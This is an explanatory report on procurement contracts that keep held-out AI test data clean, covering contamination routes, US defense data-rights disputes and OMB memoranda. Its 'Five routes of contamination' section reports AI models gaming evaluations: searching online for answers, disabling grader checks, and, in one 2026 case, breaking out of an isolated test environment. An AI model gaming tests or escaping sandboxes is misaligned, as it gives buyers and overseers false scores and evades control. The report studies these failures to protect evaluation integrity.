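# Writing procurement contracts that keep held-out test data clean for independent AI evaluation

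## Held-out tests and what can spoil them

An organization that buys an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually sets a performance standard and then tests whether the system meets it. A common method is the held-out test, a set of questions or tasks with known answers that nobody used in building the system. Because these items are new to the system, its score on them estimates how well it will handle other new cases. If information about the answers reaches the system, which researchers call contamination, the estimate is too high and the buyer may pay for an ability the system lacks. The purchase contract matters because much of what causes contamination happens on computers the buyer does not control.

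The buyer, here called the acquirer, writes the contract. The vendor sells the system but may be reselling a model that another company, the upstream developer, trains and updates. The evaluator tests the system for the acquirer and is independent of the vendor.

When the vendor and the upstream developer are separate companies, the one that knows what went into the model may have no contract with the acquirer. This split already troubles people who draft contracts. In March 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, circulated a draft clause. Its *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* made the contractor responsible for any "service provider" that owns or operates the AI system, whether or not that provider is a subcontractor. The law firm Ward & Berry objected in *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* that contractors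 typically cannot see or control an upstream provider's training data. A June redraft split the single "service provider" category into four roles with separate duties, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

### Training, weights and retraining

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs built from many simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights, together with the model's code, determine what the model outputs. To train the model, the developer runs examples through it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights wherever the output is wrong.

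The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train a model in stages. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet. The developer then refines the model, often by fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower dataset such as a collection of radiology images. After delivery, developers often update the model by fine-tuning the previous version again, which avoids repeating pre-training. In what follows, "retraining" means any later change to the weights, from light fine-tuning to replacement by a new model.

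If a test item is in the training data, training pushes the model's weights toward that item's answer. The model can then give the answer without the general ability the item was meant to measure. Evaluations therefore need held-out data, which consists of items and answers kept out of both training and tuning.

Held-out tests vary in how strictly their items are withheld. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) borrows the industrial term "golden sample" for a strict version, in which an independent party has sole custody of the items and never releases them, even after the evaluation. Many ordinary test sets do not meet this standard. Bengio and colleagues note that developers typically alternate between refining a model and testing it until the results meet their specification. A test set used this way loses some of its value, even if none of its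 items entered the training data, because the developer made choices based on its scores.

### What each party wants to keep secret

The evaluator and the model's owner each need information that the other would rather not share. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes this using sets. P_M is the information that the owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E is the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. The problem is mutual if the evaluator's private information, P_E, also overlaps with the owner's requirements, R_M.

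The owner's most valuable secret is the model's weights, which for a leading commercial model cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce. Owners also guard their training data because it is expensive to assemble, may include personal information, and could expose them to copyright claims if disclosed. An owner may also prefer not to specify which version of a model is being tested, since that would let it submit one version to the evaluator and sell another.

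The evaluator's main secret is the test, including the items and the scoring method. The evaluator needs to know the exact model version and, ideally, what the training data contained, because otherwise it cannot tell general ability from familiarity with similar examples. The model's owner wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and protecting whatever access it has. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, but this can reveal the test items.

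The acquirer often supplies the case records that the evaluator uses to build realistic test items, and it may have its own privacy or security reasons for keeping those records confidential. The acquirer also wants assurances about the model from the vendor, which is awkward for a vendor that resells someone else's model and may never have seen its weights or training data.

### A model that should have failed

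Suppose an agency wants a system that reads the file of a benefits appeal and gives the correct ruling. The contract requires 72% accuracy on 1,000 held-out appeals. The model has a true accuracy of 70%, so it should fail. However, 120 of the appeals have leaked into its training data, and it answers all of those correctly. It also gets 70% of the other 880 right, which is 616. That makes 736 correct answers, or 73.6%, so the agency accepts the system.

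In general, if a is the true accuracy and f the share of items that leaked, the expected score is

a + f(1 − a) = 0.70 + 0.12 × 0.30 = 0.736.

The formula assumes that the leaked items are of average difficulty and that the model gets all of them right. The gain comes only from leaked items the model would otherwise have missed, here 36 of the 120. A leak of only 67 items would lift the expected score to the 72% threshold.

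Chance also affects the score, since the 1,000 items are only a sample of all possible appeals. On a clean test of this size, a model with 70% true accuracy would reach 72% and pass by chance about 9% of the time. With the 120 leaked items, it would pass about 89% of the time.

If the agency knew which items had leaked, it could drop them and score the rest, which would give 616 correct out of 880, or 70%. But the agency can't identify the leaked items from the score of 73.6%. The size of the test is not unusual. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a testing program in 2026 whose first three tests have 641, 3,000 and 10,000 trials, according to its *AITE Overview*.

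### Five routes of contamination

Leaked test items are only one way a score can go wrong. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by the remedy that fails to stop it. It distinguishes five types by when the information arrived and what it was about. In one type, the information arrives during the test. In the other four, it arrives earlier, through training, and concerns the item, the evidence behind the item, a later event that settled the answer, or the general population from which the item came. The appeals system can illustrate each type.

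Contamination is direct when the items themselves reach the training data. An agency employee might paste 120 appeals into a support ticket to show the vendor what the test looks like, and the vendor's engineers might later add old tickets to a fine-tuning set. Paraphrases and translations of an item also count, though software that searches for matching wording can miss them. Whether contamination is direct depends on whether holding the test out would have prevented the exposure.

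In the derivative case, the test items stay secret but their sources are public. Suppose the agency wrote its test from decisions that the appeals tribunal published online. A model pre-trained on web pages may have memorized those rulings, even though no item ever left the agency. Angulo and colleagues consider this problem endemic to expert fields such as law and clinical genomics, where someone has to document the right answer publicly before anyone can use it in a test.

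Temporal contamination can occur when a model's training data extends past the date when the test's answers became known. For example, the agency might build a forecasting test from appeals that are pending in March. The tribunal rules on them in June, and the vendor delivers a model whose training data runs to September. Even if the test items are newly written and match nothing on the web word for word, the training data may include the rulings.

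Distributional contamination is subtler because it can happen even when the test items are new and secret. Suppose the agency publishes a sample packet in which every appeal follows one template, and the vendor trains on thousands of generated lookalikes. The model may learn that in this template a missing medical report nearly always means dismissal. Its score on the real items would then reflect familiarity with the template more than judgment about appeals. To check for this, the evaluator can choose a set of changes before scoring that shouldn't affect the correct answer, such as different names, different figures and irrelevant extra sentences, and compare results on the original and altered items.

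Finally, a model can acquire answers while the test is running. An appeals system with a search tool might look up the ruling on the tribunal's website, or open an answer file that the evaluator forgot to remove. Hamin and Edelman (2025), in *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations*, searched past test logs from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They found models that had looked online for solutions to hacking challenges, and others that had fetched newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. Models succeeded this way in at least 0.3% of logs on one benchmark and at least 0.1% on another. These rates are low, but models have become much more capable since. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI broke out of their isolated environment. According to Angulo and colleagues, the models had also worked out how to generate each task's answer from the benchmark's published code,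 which did not require breaking out.

The classification leaves out a related failure, in which a model exploits the scoring software without learning any answer. For example, the model can disable the checks that would have marked it wrong. Hamin and Edelman found such "grader gaming" in at least 4.8% of logs on a third benchmark. A contract term that covers only leaked answers would not address this problem.

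Angulo and colleagues argue that withholding the items closes the direct route and none of the others. The tribunal's decisions remain on the web however carefully the agency guards its test, and a secret item can still follow a familiar template. Each of the remaining routes needs its own remedy:

- derivative: items whose answers require combining several sources, and checks on where the source material has appeared
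- temporal: cases that were still undecided when the model's training data ended
- distributional: altered or freshly generated versions of the items
- acquired: a test environment cleared of answers and cut off from the network, with a review of what the model did during the run

This seems right about closing the routes, but it somewhat understates how much secrecy can narrow them. A model cannot look up an answer key that has never been on a network, and a vendor that has never seen the test template will find it harder to train a model on it. Current practice is far from covering all five. None of the 38 published documents in the same paper's audit did.

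Whether prior exposure counts as contamination also depends on what the agency is buying. Recall is the ability under test if the agency wants a tool that recalls published rulings, but it inflates the score if the agency wants sound decisions on new appeals. The contract therefore has to specify the ability being tested before anyone can determine whether the test is clean.

### Who sees the items

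The exposure of the items depends heavily on who runs the model during the test.

| Arrangement | Who sees the items | What the acquirer takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vendor runs the test | The vendor, usually with the answers | The vendor ran the test as described and reported all of it |
| The evaluator uses hosted access | The evaluator and whoever hosts the model | The host keeps no copies, and the tested model is the delivered one |
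| The evaluator runs the weights | The evaluator | The weights it received are the ones in the delivered system |

When the vendor runs the test, the acquirer receives a report. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the evaluation tools of three commercial suppliers and found that none cryptographically signs its results, so the acquirer has to trust the developer to report honestly and completely. Any test items the acquirer hands over for such a test are no longer meaningfully held out from the vendor.

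With hosted access, the evaluator sends test items over a network to a model running on the vendor's or upstream developer's computers. The evaluator can keep the answers to itself, but the host can record every question, and a competent host could work out many of the answers. Some hosts promise to retain nothing, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider can verify this. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, requires zero-retention agreements from every model provider it tests, yet still calls the items it sends them "semi-private" because some may leak over time. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark with a private portion, says the private test should not go ahead unless the host can give an adequate guarantee against retention and reuse.

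Hosted access also lets the host control which model answers. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars detected emissions tests and changed how the cars ran. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it would not need detection software.

If the evaluator runs the weights on its own computers, neither the vendor nor the upstream developer has to see a test item. NIST (2026) describes a new program along these lines, with a sequestered environment in which NIST acts as a neutral party, taking datasets from some participants and models from others. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect both as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material. At launch, the program had results from only one model. The arrangement also requires owners to hand over their weights, which they guard more closely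 than anything else. Information about the test data can still leak, because a developer who receives a score after each submission can use the scores to infer what the private set contains, as *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* warns.

### What the contract has to secure

An acquirer that wants an independent test therefore needs three things from the contract. The first is clean data, which requires keeping test items out of training and setting test rules that deal with the other four routes. The second is access for the evaluator to the exact model that the vendor will deliver. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) proposes that joint testing programs provide such access directly and for several years, with its duration and renewal in writing, and the same conditions suit a purchase. The third is records of what the model was trained on. *Test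 of Time* (Zhang, Dev, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most leading developers do not release their training data, even when they release the weights, which makes it extremely difficult to check directly for overlap. Without records, the agency in the example has no dependable way to find its 120 leaked items.

Retraining complicates all three. Suppose the vendor replaces the appeals model nine months after delivery. The access terms may cover only the old version, the records may stop at the old training run, and if the first test used hosted access, the 1,000 items may now be in the host's logs. Later training also does not reliably remove the effect of an earlier leak. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports that the advantage from leaked items can seem to fade as pre-training continues on clean data, then return during post-training. The agency could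 write 1,000 new items for every update, which would be expensive, or reuse the old ones without being sure that the score still measures the same thing.

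## What defense data-rights disputes show

The US Department of Defense has argued with its suppliers for four decades over a problem much like the appeals agency's. It buys a complicated machine, and the manufacturer keeps the drawings and software that explain how the machine works. Years later the department finds that it cannot repair the machine, or buy parts from anyone else, without the manufacturer's consent. The dispute is over data rights, the buyer's license to use, copy and share technical data or software that a contractor supplies. The rules on data rights have long applied to buyers who need information that sellers want to keep secret, though nobody wrote them with held-out tests in mind.

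### From the $435 hammer to the 1995 rules

In 1983 the public learned that the Navy had paid $435 for a hammer. Part of that price came from the supplier's accounting, which spread overhead evenly over the cheap and expensive items in one order. But the armed services did often have to buy spare parts from the original manufacturer, because they lacked either the drawings or the right to show them to a competitor.

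In 1984, Congress passed a law that pushed agencies toward competitive bidding. Another law that year required the Secretary of Defense to define, by regulation, what interest the government and its contractors each have in technical data. It also gave contracting officers, who sign and administer contracts for the government, a procedure for challenging a contractor's claim that its data are restricted. Amendments in 1986 tied the government's license more closely to who paid for development. The details stayed in dispute until a committee of government and industry members, which Congress ordered in 1991, worked out the rules that took effect in 1995.

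Those rules are part of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), and defense contracts still use their categories. They treat technical data, such as drawings and manuals, separately from software. They also prescribe the exact wording of the labels, called legends, that a contractor must put on data it wants to restrict, as the law firm Taft explains in *Legending Your Technical Data May Differ for Government and Third Parties*.

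### Who paid decides the license

Even when a government pays for all of a design's development, it usually holds only a license, and the contractor remains the owner, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2021) points out. The breadth of the license depends mainly on who paid to develop the item.

| License | When it usually applies | What the government may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlimited | The government paid for all the development | Use, change and release the data for any purpose |
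| Government purpose | The government and the contractor both paid | Use the data itself and share it for government work, but not for commercial use; the license normally becomes unlimited after five years |
| Limited | Technical data about an item the contractor developed entirely at its own expense | Use the data internally, with a few exceptions such as emergency repair |
| Restricted | Software the contractor developed entirely at its own expense | Run the program on one computer at a time, keep backups and modify it, with narrow rights to share |
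| Specifically negotiated | The parties agree on different terms | Whatever they agree, but no less than limited or restricted rights |
| Commercial | The contractor sells the product to the public | For software, whatever the vendor's usual license permits; for technical data, mostly internal use |

The size of each party's contribution does not matter. If a contractor spends $10 million on a pump and the government adds $100,000 toward the same development, the funding is mixed and the government gets government purpose rights. Contractors can protect themselves by dividing the item into parts, since the rules apply the funding test at the lowest practicable level. If the government's $100,000 went only into the pump's valve, the contractor can still claim limited rights in the rest.

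As an exception, the government gets broad rights in the information needed to install, operate and maintain a product, or to train people to use it, even if the contractor paid for all the development. The exception doesn't cover detailed manufacturing data. In *FlightSafety International v. Secretary of the Air Force* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears most appeals about federal contracts, upheld the Air Force's challenge to restrictive legends on data of this kind, even though FlightSafety had developed the underlying products privately and sold them commercially. No equivalent exception covers the information a buyer needs to test a product independently.

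For AI, the commercial row is likely to matter most. A vendor that offers the same model to banks and hospitals will call it a commercial product, and defense buyers normally take commercial software on the terms the vendor offers everyone. The funding test then matters little, and the agency's right to test the model depends on the vendor's standard license. Such licenses can be restrictive; some database companies, for example, have long forbidden customers to publish benchmark results.

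### License, delivery and format are separate purchases

In a defense contract, the rights clause licenses the agency to use the data the contractor delivers, and a separate list sets out which data the contractor has to deliver. If a drawing is not on the list, the agency can hold unlimited rights in it and still have no copy to use.

A third way the purchase can fail is that the data arrives in a form the buyer can't use. A scanned drawing might satisfy the delivery list but be of little use to a machine shop that needs the original design file. Similarly, an agency buying an AI model might receive the weights without the code that runs them, or a summary of the training records that no one can search for a particular test item.

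Congress has tried to address missing deliveries through deferred ordering, which lets the government order data after signing the contract. Under the older standard clause, the government can order any technical data or software that the contractor generated while performing the contract, until three years after the government accepts the last item. It pays only for converting and delivering the data, because it has already paid for the work that produced them.

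At the end of 2011 Congress expanded this power to let the government demand, at any time, technical data the contractor had "generated or utilized" in performing the contract. The government had to need the data for work such as repairs, upgrades or repurchase, and the data generally had to concern something it had helped pay for. Contractors objected particularly to "utilized", because almost any company uses older, privately funded know-how in its government work. At the end of 2016 Congress removed the word and barred demands made more than six years after the government accepts the last item or the contract ends, whichever is later.

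That change would matter a great deal for an AI purchase. Suppose a vendor takes a model that an upstream developer trained two years ago and fine-tunes it on an agency's appeals. The fine-tuned weights are "generated" in the ordinary sense, because they come from performing the contract, while the original weights and training data are only "utilized." The narrower power therefore doesn't cover the records most likely to show whether the test items leaked during pre-training. It may not cover the fine-tuned weights either, since the statute applies to technical data and it is unclear whether weights qualify.

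### Boeing's warning to third parties

A buyer that has the license and the files may still have trouble with the legends on the files. In the leading case, which concerned an electronic warfare system for the F-15 fighter, two contracts required Boeing to deliver technical data to the Air Force with unlimited rights. Boeing put a legend on the data telling third parties, such as other contractors, that Boeing still had rights in the data. The Air Force rejected the deliveries, and in July 2017 its contracting officer ordered Boeing to correct the markings at its own expense.

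The Air Force and Boeing disagreed about two consecutive sentences in the standard clause. The first lets a contractor restrict the government's rights only by marking the data. The second lists the authorized legends, which did not include Boeing's. The Air Force read the list as complete, so that any other legend was forbidden. Boeing argued that both sentences were about restrictions on the government, and that its legend restricted only third parties.

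The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals (2019) ruled against Boeing. Boeing appealed with the support of the Chamber of Commerce (2019), which argued that the ruling raised substantial concerns for companies doing business with the government. In *The Boeing Company v. Secretary of the Air Force* (2020), the Federal Circuit agreed with Boeing that the clause does not govern legends that restrict only third parties. The court reasoned that the clause's first sentence would be unnecessary if the clause banned every unlisted legend.

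Boeing had not yet won, because the court sent back to the board the question of whether Boeing's legend also restricted the government. The parties settled in November 2022, before the board answered it. Under the settlement, which is attached to the board's *Order of Dismissal* (2022), the Air Force accepted the rejected data and the two sides agreed on a new legend. The legend identifies Boeing as the owner, lets outside recipients use the data for government contracts, and requires permission from either Boeing or the government for any other use. Boeing agreed that the legend does not limit the government's rights. Each side paid its own legal costs, and the Air Force took no position on whether the legend preserves any trade secrets Boeing might have.

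Settling what a label could say took more than five years, from the contracting officer's decision to the dismissal. Such labels are aimed at third parties like AI evaluators. If a vendor delivers documentation with a label forbidding "unauthorized analysis," the agency may be free to test the model, but the evaluator's lawyers may advise against opening the file. The vendor might replace the model several times before a tribunal rules on the label.

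### A license nobody wrote down

The Navy's dispute with the German company Bitmanagement shows what can go wrong when the terms for commercial software are unclear. The Navy bought 119 licenses for Bitmanagement's 3D viewing program through a reseller, without a direct contract with the company, then installed the program on more than 400,000 computers. In 2016 Bitmanagement sued for almost $600 million, alleging copyright infringement.

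The Federal Circuit ruled in 2021 that the parties' conduct had created an implied license, which allowed the Navy to install the program widely only if it used a tool that tracked how many people were running the program at once. The Navy had infringed because it had not used the tool properly. A lower court then awarded Bitmanagement $154,400, based on what licenses for the Navy's actual use would have cost, and the Federal Circuit upheld that award in 2025.

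The Navy paid little, but the arrangement closely resembles an AI purchase through a reseller. The developer, the reseller and the buyer each had a different understanding of what the buyer could copy, and a court took years to reconstruct a license from emails and conduct. An evaluator that needs to run a model on its own computers may make several copies of the weights. The contract should authorize those copies in writing, with the developer's consent.

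### The F-35's missing data

The F-35 fighter may be the most expensive example of buying too little data. According to *Who Controls the Wrench*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defense policy once encouraged long-term support from contractors, which often left the manufacturer in control of the data needed for repairs. The F-35 program relied heavily on its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, for this support.

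In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, warned about the consequences and recommended that the F-35 program work out which technical data rights the government already had, what other data it needed, and what those data would cost. In 2023 GAO reported that the F-35 fleet could perform its missions only about 55% of the time, far below the program's goal, and that more than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair. It listed missing technical data among the causes, along with shortages of spare parts, delays in setting up repair depots, and inadequate training for mechanics.

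The issue was still open in December 2026. The House text of the annual defense policy bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on carrying out GAO's recommendations about the F-35's technical data needs.

It's hard to say how much of the F-35's trouble comes from data rights, because GAO found several causes. Contractors' supporters make a similar point about other weapons. *Beware the Pentagon's "Right to Repair" Crusade*, an opinion piece in RealClearDefense, cites a GAO study of Army combat vehicles in which a lack of parts accounted for 70% of the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's readiness shortfalls. That is evidence against blaming intellectual property for everything, but a shortage of parts can itself result from only one company having the drawings.

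### Two attempts at a right to repair

In 2025 both chambers of Congress tried to solve the problem by adding "right to repair" provisions to their versions of the defense policy bill for fiscal 2026. The provisions were meant to give the military the data and tools to fix its own equipment, but the two versions differed on how it would get the data. The House's section 1832 called for "data-as-a-service," in which the contractor keeps the repair data and military personnel consult them over a network. The watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025) urged Congress to adopt the Senate's section 836 instead.

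Data-as-a-service for equipment repair is similar to hosted access for AI evaluation. The user can see only what the contractor chooses to show, and only while the network and the contract last. These limits may sometimes be tolerable for a mechanic, but an evaluator would also be exposing its test items to the contractor.

Neither provision survived, and negotiators removed most of the repair language from the final bill in December 2025, as Defense Daily reported in *‘Right To Repair’ Reforms Mostly Stripped From Final FY ‘26 NDAA*. The sponsors of the Senate version objected in *Warren, Sheehy Blast Removal of Right to Repair from NDAA* (2025) that the Trump administration and several military leaders had backed the reform. The compromise requires the department to build a digital inventory of its weapon-system technical data, according to Holland & Knight (2025). The inventory gives the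 department no new rights, but it could show officials what they already have.

Supporters tried again in 2026. The House Armed Services Committee added new right-to-repair provisions to the fiscal 2027 defense policy bill, which it approved by 44 votes to 12 (Breaking Defense, *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language*, 2026). Under the House amendment, the Defense Department would get government purpose rights unless the contractor supplied evidence for a narrower license (National Security Journal, 2026). The full House passed its bill with repair provisions included (*House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee similarly moved to make contractors justify restrictions on technical data and to let troops make urgent repairs themselves.

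Military leaders added to the pressure. In July the Marine Corps' second-ranking officer wrote that limits on repair data were causing "significant" issues, according to Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026). But supporters had seen provisions with broad backing disappear before. Congress had enacted neither version by November 19, when the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) and its allies published a letter, *Congress Must Keep Right-to-Repair in the NDAA* (2026), asking negotiators to keep either one.

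Even if Congress made government purpose rights the default, the change would probably do little to help AI testing. The developer of a large commercial model could easily overcome the default by showing that private investors paid for the model. An acquirer that wants access to the model should negotiate for it now rather than wait for Congress.

### The contractors' case and the reply

Contractors have good reasons to resist broad data rights. A company that spends its own money on a new engine expects to recover it through sales, repairs and upgrades. If the government can give the engine's design to a rival, the rival can offer the same work without paying for the research. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) raises this objection in *Defense Right to Repair Proposals Shouldn’t Compromise IP, Innovation, or Safety* (2025), warning that the fiscal 2026 proposals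 could have sent privately funded data to a contractor's direct competitors and allowed reverse engineering.

The second worry is that companies will stop bidding. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) argues that small and midsize companies would suffer most because they depend on intellectual property to justify the cost of developing technology. It adds that the Pentagon can already negotiate for the data it needs, one contract at a time.

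That last point is also the best argument for the usual reply, that the government should ask for narrow licenses and get prices for them before it chooses a supplier. Under a priced option, each bidder names a price for a defined set of data and rights, which the government can buy later at that price. The contractor gives up nothing unless the government pays, and a license limited to repair or testing need not let a competitor build the product.

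Timing matters because competition ends when the government signs the contract. POGO's fact sheet, *The Right to Repair for the United States Military*, cites GAO's finding that contractors sometimes bid low on a weapon to profit from maintaining it. Operation and maintenance can be up to 70% of a program's total cost. A contractor with that plan has a strong incentive to charge heavily for repair data after it wins. It will also charge for an option to buy the data if the government asks for one before award, but at that stage the government can compare its price with a rival's.

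In *Trade Secrecy and the Government's Right To Repair*, Rowe and Kearby reach a compatible conclusion from trade secret law. They argue that the conflict comes from failing to use existing methods of managed disclosure, and that the law allows it to be resolved. Companies already show secrets to suppliers and business partners under confidentiality agreements.

Industry groups have offered little hard evidence that companies will leave. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren dismissed their objections as "unproven conjectures," although its own estimate of billions of dollars in savings is also a projection. Priced options work poorly when only one company can make the product, or when the buyer doesn't yet know which data it will need. Some bidders may also decline to name a price, because defense rules generally forbid the government to require them to give up rights in privately funded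 technical data to win a contract.

The contractors' case is weaker for AI testing because an evaluator only needs to run the model and report a score, not build or sell anything. If the contract bars the evaluator from working for competitors and from keeping copies, most of ITIF's objection no longer applies. The contractors' case is stronger on theft, because a thief can run stolen weights at once but would have to build a factory to use a stolen drawing. A narrow license does not prevent theft, so the vendor can reasonably ask for strong security as well.

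### Are weights software?

The defense categories depend on whether something is software or technical data, and a model's weights fit neither definition neatly. The DFARS defines a computer program as a set of instructions, rules or routines that can cause a computer to perform an operation. Software includes programs and related material, such as algorithms and formulae, that would allow someone to recreate the programs. It excludes databases, which are collections of data in a form a computer can process. Technical data means recorded information of a scientific or technical nature, and excludes software.

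Weights are arguably software because they determine what the model does. The code that runs a large model can be short, and the same code might rule on appeals or write poetry depending on the weights. But weights are numbers that the code reads and multiplies. They contain no instructions, so they look more like a database. If they are a database, they are probably technical data, because the numbers record the result of a technical process. No court appears to have decided the question.

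Whether model weights count as software or technical data affects who can test the model. Suppose a vendor develops a noncommercial model entirely at its own expense. If the weights are software, the agency gets restricted rights and may run them on only one computer at a time, which is a problem if the model needs several machines. If they are technical data, the agency gets limited rights and can use them internally. Neither license lets the agency share the weights freely with outside evaluators.

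Both licenses have an exception that lets the government share the material with a "covered Government support contractor," a company that gives it independent and impartial advice on managing or overseeing a program. The company can't be affiliated with the main contractor or that contractor's direct competitors, and it must accept limits on how it uses the material. An independent AI evaluator could fit this description well. But the exception does not override the vendor's standard license for commercial software, so an agency buying a commercial model needs to negotiate an equivalent.

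Fine-tuning at government expense also complicates the funding test. If the vendor puts everything the model learns from the agency's appeals into an adapter, a small separate set of weights that works alongside the original ones, the adapter can be treated as government-funded and the original model as privately funded. If the vendor instead adjusts all the original weights, public and private money have both funded the same weights. The agency could then argue that the whole model has mixed funding, which would give the government purpose rights in it. The upstream developer would presumably fight that argument hard, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

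### Who owns the training data and the test?

A training set is easier to classify. It is a collection of data that a computer can process, so it fits the definition of a database, not software. Whether it is also technical data depends on its contents. A set of radar measurements is surely technical, but a set of benefits rulings may not be. If the training set is not technical data, the standard clause would give the agency no license to it, whoever paid for it, and the agency would need a term that names the training set.

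The test set matters more because its value depends on keeping it from the vendor. If federal employees write the items, the government has no US copyright in them. The standard government property clause doesn't cover them either, because it excludes intellectual property and software. Another defense clause limits how a contractor may use information from the government, but it applies to material marked with restrictive legends, typically another contractor's. An agency that sends its own unmarked test items to a vendor may therefore have little protection beyond any confidentiality terms it wrote into the contract.

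If the evaluator builds the test under a government contract, the agency may get unlimited rights in it. The standard clause grants such rights in "test data" that a contractor produces when the contract calls for the testing. It isn't clear whether "test data" covers a test's questions or only its results, and no court appears to have applied the term to an AI test set.

Even unlimited rights would not keep the test secret. The agency could do what it likes with the items, but the evaluator would still own them, as Boeing still owned its F-15 data. Unless the contract forbids it, the evaluator could sell them to the vendor as training material. The legend from the Boeing settlement would be a poor safeguard because it lets outside recipients use the data for government contracts, and a vendor could say that this covers training a model for an agency.

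The existing "special works" clause is a better starting point for defense buyers, who can use it when the government needs to control the distribution of something a contractor creates. Under it, the contractor assigns its copyright to the government. Copyright alone doesn't stop someone from reading the test items and training on similar ones, so the agency also needs the evaluator and anyone else who handles the test to promise secrecy and agree to an explicit ban on training.

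### What carries over to AI testing

Defense data-rights disputes support four practices that an AI buyer can adopt with little change. The first is to price the rights before choosing a vendor. An agency that asks for evaluator access after signing can buy it only from that vendor, and if the model is commercial and privately funded, the agency probably can't rely on a statute to get access.

The buyer should also order delivery separately from the license. A right to test the model is of little use unless the contract requires the vendor to provide the weights or a working connection to the right version. The contract should also require delivery of training records, especially those an upstream developer created before the contract began. The 2016 change to deferred ordering shows that a power to order data can easily fail to cover older material.

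The contract should specify a format that the evaluator has tried. For weights, this means a package that runs on the evaluator's computers and reproduces a few known outputs, and for training records, files that the evaluator can search. The agency can require a sample before award, when it can still easily reject a bidder whose files don't open.

Finally, the agency should read the legends and license terms as soon as they arrive and challenge any that would stop the evaluator from working. Defense law gives the government up to six years to challenge markings on technical data, but an AI buyer can't wait nearly that long. It is better to agree on the permitted legends in the contract and make correction of any others a condition of acceptance.

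The defense approach doesn't work for products that change often. A drawing of a valve stays accurate for as long as the valve is in service, so the government can order it once and use it for decades. But a vendor may replace the appeals model every few months. If it updates the model as part of its commercial business, the new weights may not count as something it generated under the agency's contract. The old weights may also be gone, unless someone had a duty to keep them. The contract's access and delivery terms therefore have to cover each version the agency uses.

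Unlike drawings, test items also become less useful with exposure. A repair manual works equally well after a hundred mechanics have read it, and it does no harm if the manufacturer has a copy. Defense data rights developed to get information from the contractor. An AI buyer needs that too, but it also has to keep its test items from the contractor.

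## What current purchasing rules and clauses say about testing

Since 2024 the US government has given its agencies written instructions on getting access to a vendor's model and keeping the test away from the vendor. The instructions vary in how binding they are. A contractor that "must" deliver something breaches the contract if it doesn't, while one that must use "reasonable efforts" or "best efforts" breaches it only if it doesn't try hard enough. In a memorandum to agencies, "should" is advice.

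### The White House memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, issued two memoranda on AI in 2024. In the first, M-24-10, OMB warned about overfitting to known test data, which means fitting a system so closely to one test that its score no longer predicts its performance on new cases. If an agency tested a system on data the developer might have seen, the agency was supposed to ensure, where appropriate, that the developer had not trained on that data. The warning was sensible but hard to act on without training records. The second, M-24-18, covered purchasing. OMB rescinded both in April 2025.

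OMB's current purchasing memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025), relies more on who holds the data. It requires AI contracts to let agencies evaluate a system regularly, for example every quarter. For an independent evaluation, agencies must use data they have defined themselves. The memorandum adds that the vendor "should not" have access to that data, and that it should closely resemble what the system will handle in use. Vendors must provide the access and time that the evaluation needs.

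Secrecy is the weakest of these provisions because it is only advised. An agency that tests the appeals system on its own 1,000 cases meets the requirements even if the vendor read every case a month earlier.

The advice is also hard to follow with hosted access, because the host receives every question. Vought suggests that agencies consider building a test environment on their own networks, which would avoid this problem if the vendor agrees to install the model there. But the memorandum doesn't give agencies a right to the weights. The closest it comes is a list of ways to avoid depending on one vendor, which includes rights to models produced under the contract. Such rights might cover a fine-tuned appeals model, but not the general model it was built from.

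The requests for realistic data and secret data can also conflict, because the most realistic appeals are old ones whose rulings may already be public.

Agencies may also let the vendor run the test "when most appropriate." They must then monitor the testing closely and obtain results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. The memorandum has no criteria for when vendor testing is appropriate, so this could become a large exception. An agency short of staff could decide that the vendor is best placed to run the test, which would give the vendor the test items.

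A separate passage requires contracts to permanently prohibit vendors from using non-public agency inputs, and the resulting outputs, to train "publicly or commercially available" AI without the agency's explicit consent. This should cover most leaks from a hosted test into a vendor's general model. But a version fine-tuned for one agency is arguably neither public nor commercially available. A vendor could claim that the ban still allows it to train that version, which is the one the agency would be testing, on anything the agency sends, including test questions.

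Vought encourages agencies to require that a retrained version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor go back to the old version if the new one falls short. Agencies should also consider asking for notice of new features. The memorandum's guidance on training data records is even lighter. Vought encourages agencies to obtain documentation that supports transparency, and mentions that agencies could reward documentation of how a developer built its foundation model when they compare bids.

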